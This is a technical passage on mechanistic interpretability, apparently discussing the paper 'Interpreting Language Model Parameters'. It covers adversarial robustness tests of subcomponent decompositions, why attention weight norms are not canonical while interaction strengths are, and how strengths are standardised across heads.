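With enough search, an optimiser can find combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose partial removal ruins the model's predictions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that perfect robustness may be too strict a requirement, since an optimiser can also exploit tiny random interactions between pieces that play no real role in processing a given text. How much robustness a trustworthy decomposition needs is an open question.

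One example shows why the weaker tests aren't enough. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents alone raise this to 0.895, and their roles are easy to interpret: some carry the femaleness of "princess" forward, and others respond to the verb. But when damaging masks are applied to the remaining subcomponents, the probability falls below 0.0005. With a larger set of 150 subcomponents, it stays at 0.443 under such masks. The six are enough to produce "her" on their own, but they leave out most of what prevents the model from preferring other words.

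### Weight norms and interaction strengths

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses the norm, or length, of each slice $U_c^h$ as a first indication of where a subcomponent is located. Changing the coordinates inside head $h$ by $M$ changes these slices but not the directions $V_c$ in the residual stream:

$$U_{K,c'}^h \to M\, U_{K,c'}^h, \qquad U_{Q,c}^h \to M^{-\top} U_{Q,c}^h.$$

Even with rotary encoding, $M$ can scale each plane, which is enough to change the norms. The interaction strength stays the same, because an allowed $M$ commutes with $R_\tau$:

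$$U_{Q,c}^{h\top} M^{-1} R_\tau M\, U_{K,c'}^h = U_{Q,c}^{h\top} R_\tau\, U_{K,c'}^h.$$

For example, if a pair's query and key slices point the same way in each of two heads, we can multiply the second head's queries by 10 and divide its keys by 10.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Query norms in heads 1 and 2 | 3 and 1 | 3 and 10 |
| Key norms in heads 1 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 0.2 |
| Interaction strengths at offset zero | 6 and 2 | 6 and 2 |

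Judged by its query norm, the pair seems to belong mostly to head 1 before the change and to head 2 afterwards, so the interaction strengths are more reliable. The main conclusions about layer 1 don't depend on norms. The interaction strengths also place the "it is" detector in heads 3 and 5, and removing a subcomponent has the same effect on attention in every equivalent set of weights.

The scale and sign of $U_c$ and $V_c$ are conventions, because doubling $U_c$ and halving $V_c$, or flipping both signs, leaves the subcomponent unchanged. To compare pairs without reference to a particular text, the paper multiplies the interaction strength by the lengths of the two reading directions and sets the signs by the average activation on tokens where each subcomponent matters. The full contribution to a score on a given text needs neither correction, because the readings of the two tokens already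 account for scale and sign.

Value slices are even less reliable, since rotary encoding doesn't restrict $N$ and stretching can change their norms in almost any way. The corresponding reliable quantity is $V_{O,c}^{h} \cdot U_{V,c'}^h$, which measures how strongly head $h$ passes to output subcomponent $c$ what value subcomponent $c'$ reads. It comes from multiplying out $W_{OV}$, where $N$ cancels.

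The decomposition's main losses compare the model's predictions, so it depends less on the stored coordinates than an autoencoder on head results does. An equivalent model has an equivalent decomposition with the same prediction losses. Only the penalty on the remainder measures squared weights directly, and rotations inside a head don't change that penalty.

### Comparing scores between heads

Interaction strengths are canonical for a given decomposition, but equal strengths in two heads can have different effects because each head has its own softmax. Suppose a pair adds 2 to the previous token's score in two heads that each read ten tokens. In the first head, all ten tokens would otherwise score 0. In the second, the first token in the text would otherwise score 6 and the rest 0.

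| Attention to the previous token | Without the pair | With the pair |
|---|---|---|
| First head | 10% | 45% |
| Second head | 0.2% | 1.8% |

The two contributions add up to 4 for the layer, but that total is meaningless because no softmax receives it. Each softmax also cancels any amount that a pair adds equally to every token's score.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore standardises the strengths within each head by subtracting their average over all pairs and offsets, then dividing by their standard deviation. A standardised strength shows how a pair ranks among the others in the same head, but not how much attention it moves. In a head whose scores are all tiny, the top pair can have a high standardised strength even though attention stays almost uniform. Changes in the attention pattern after removing a pair are easier to compare between heads, because they all lie on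 a scale from zero to one. An analyst can thus describe once, for the whole layer, what the pair 316 and 329 reads, but needs a separate curve for each of the six heads to describe how the pair shifts attention with distance.
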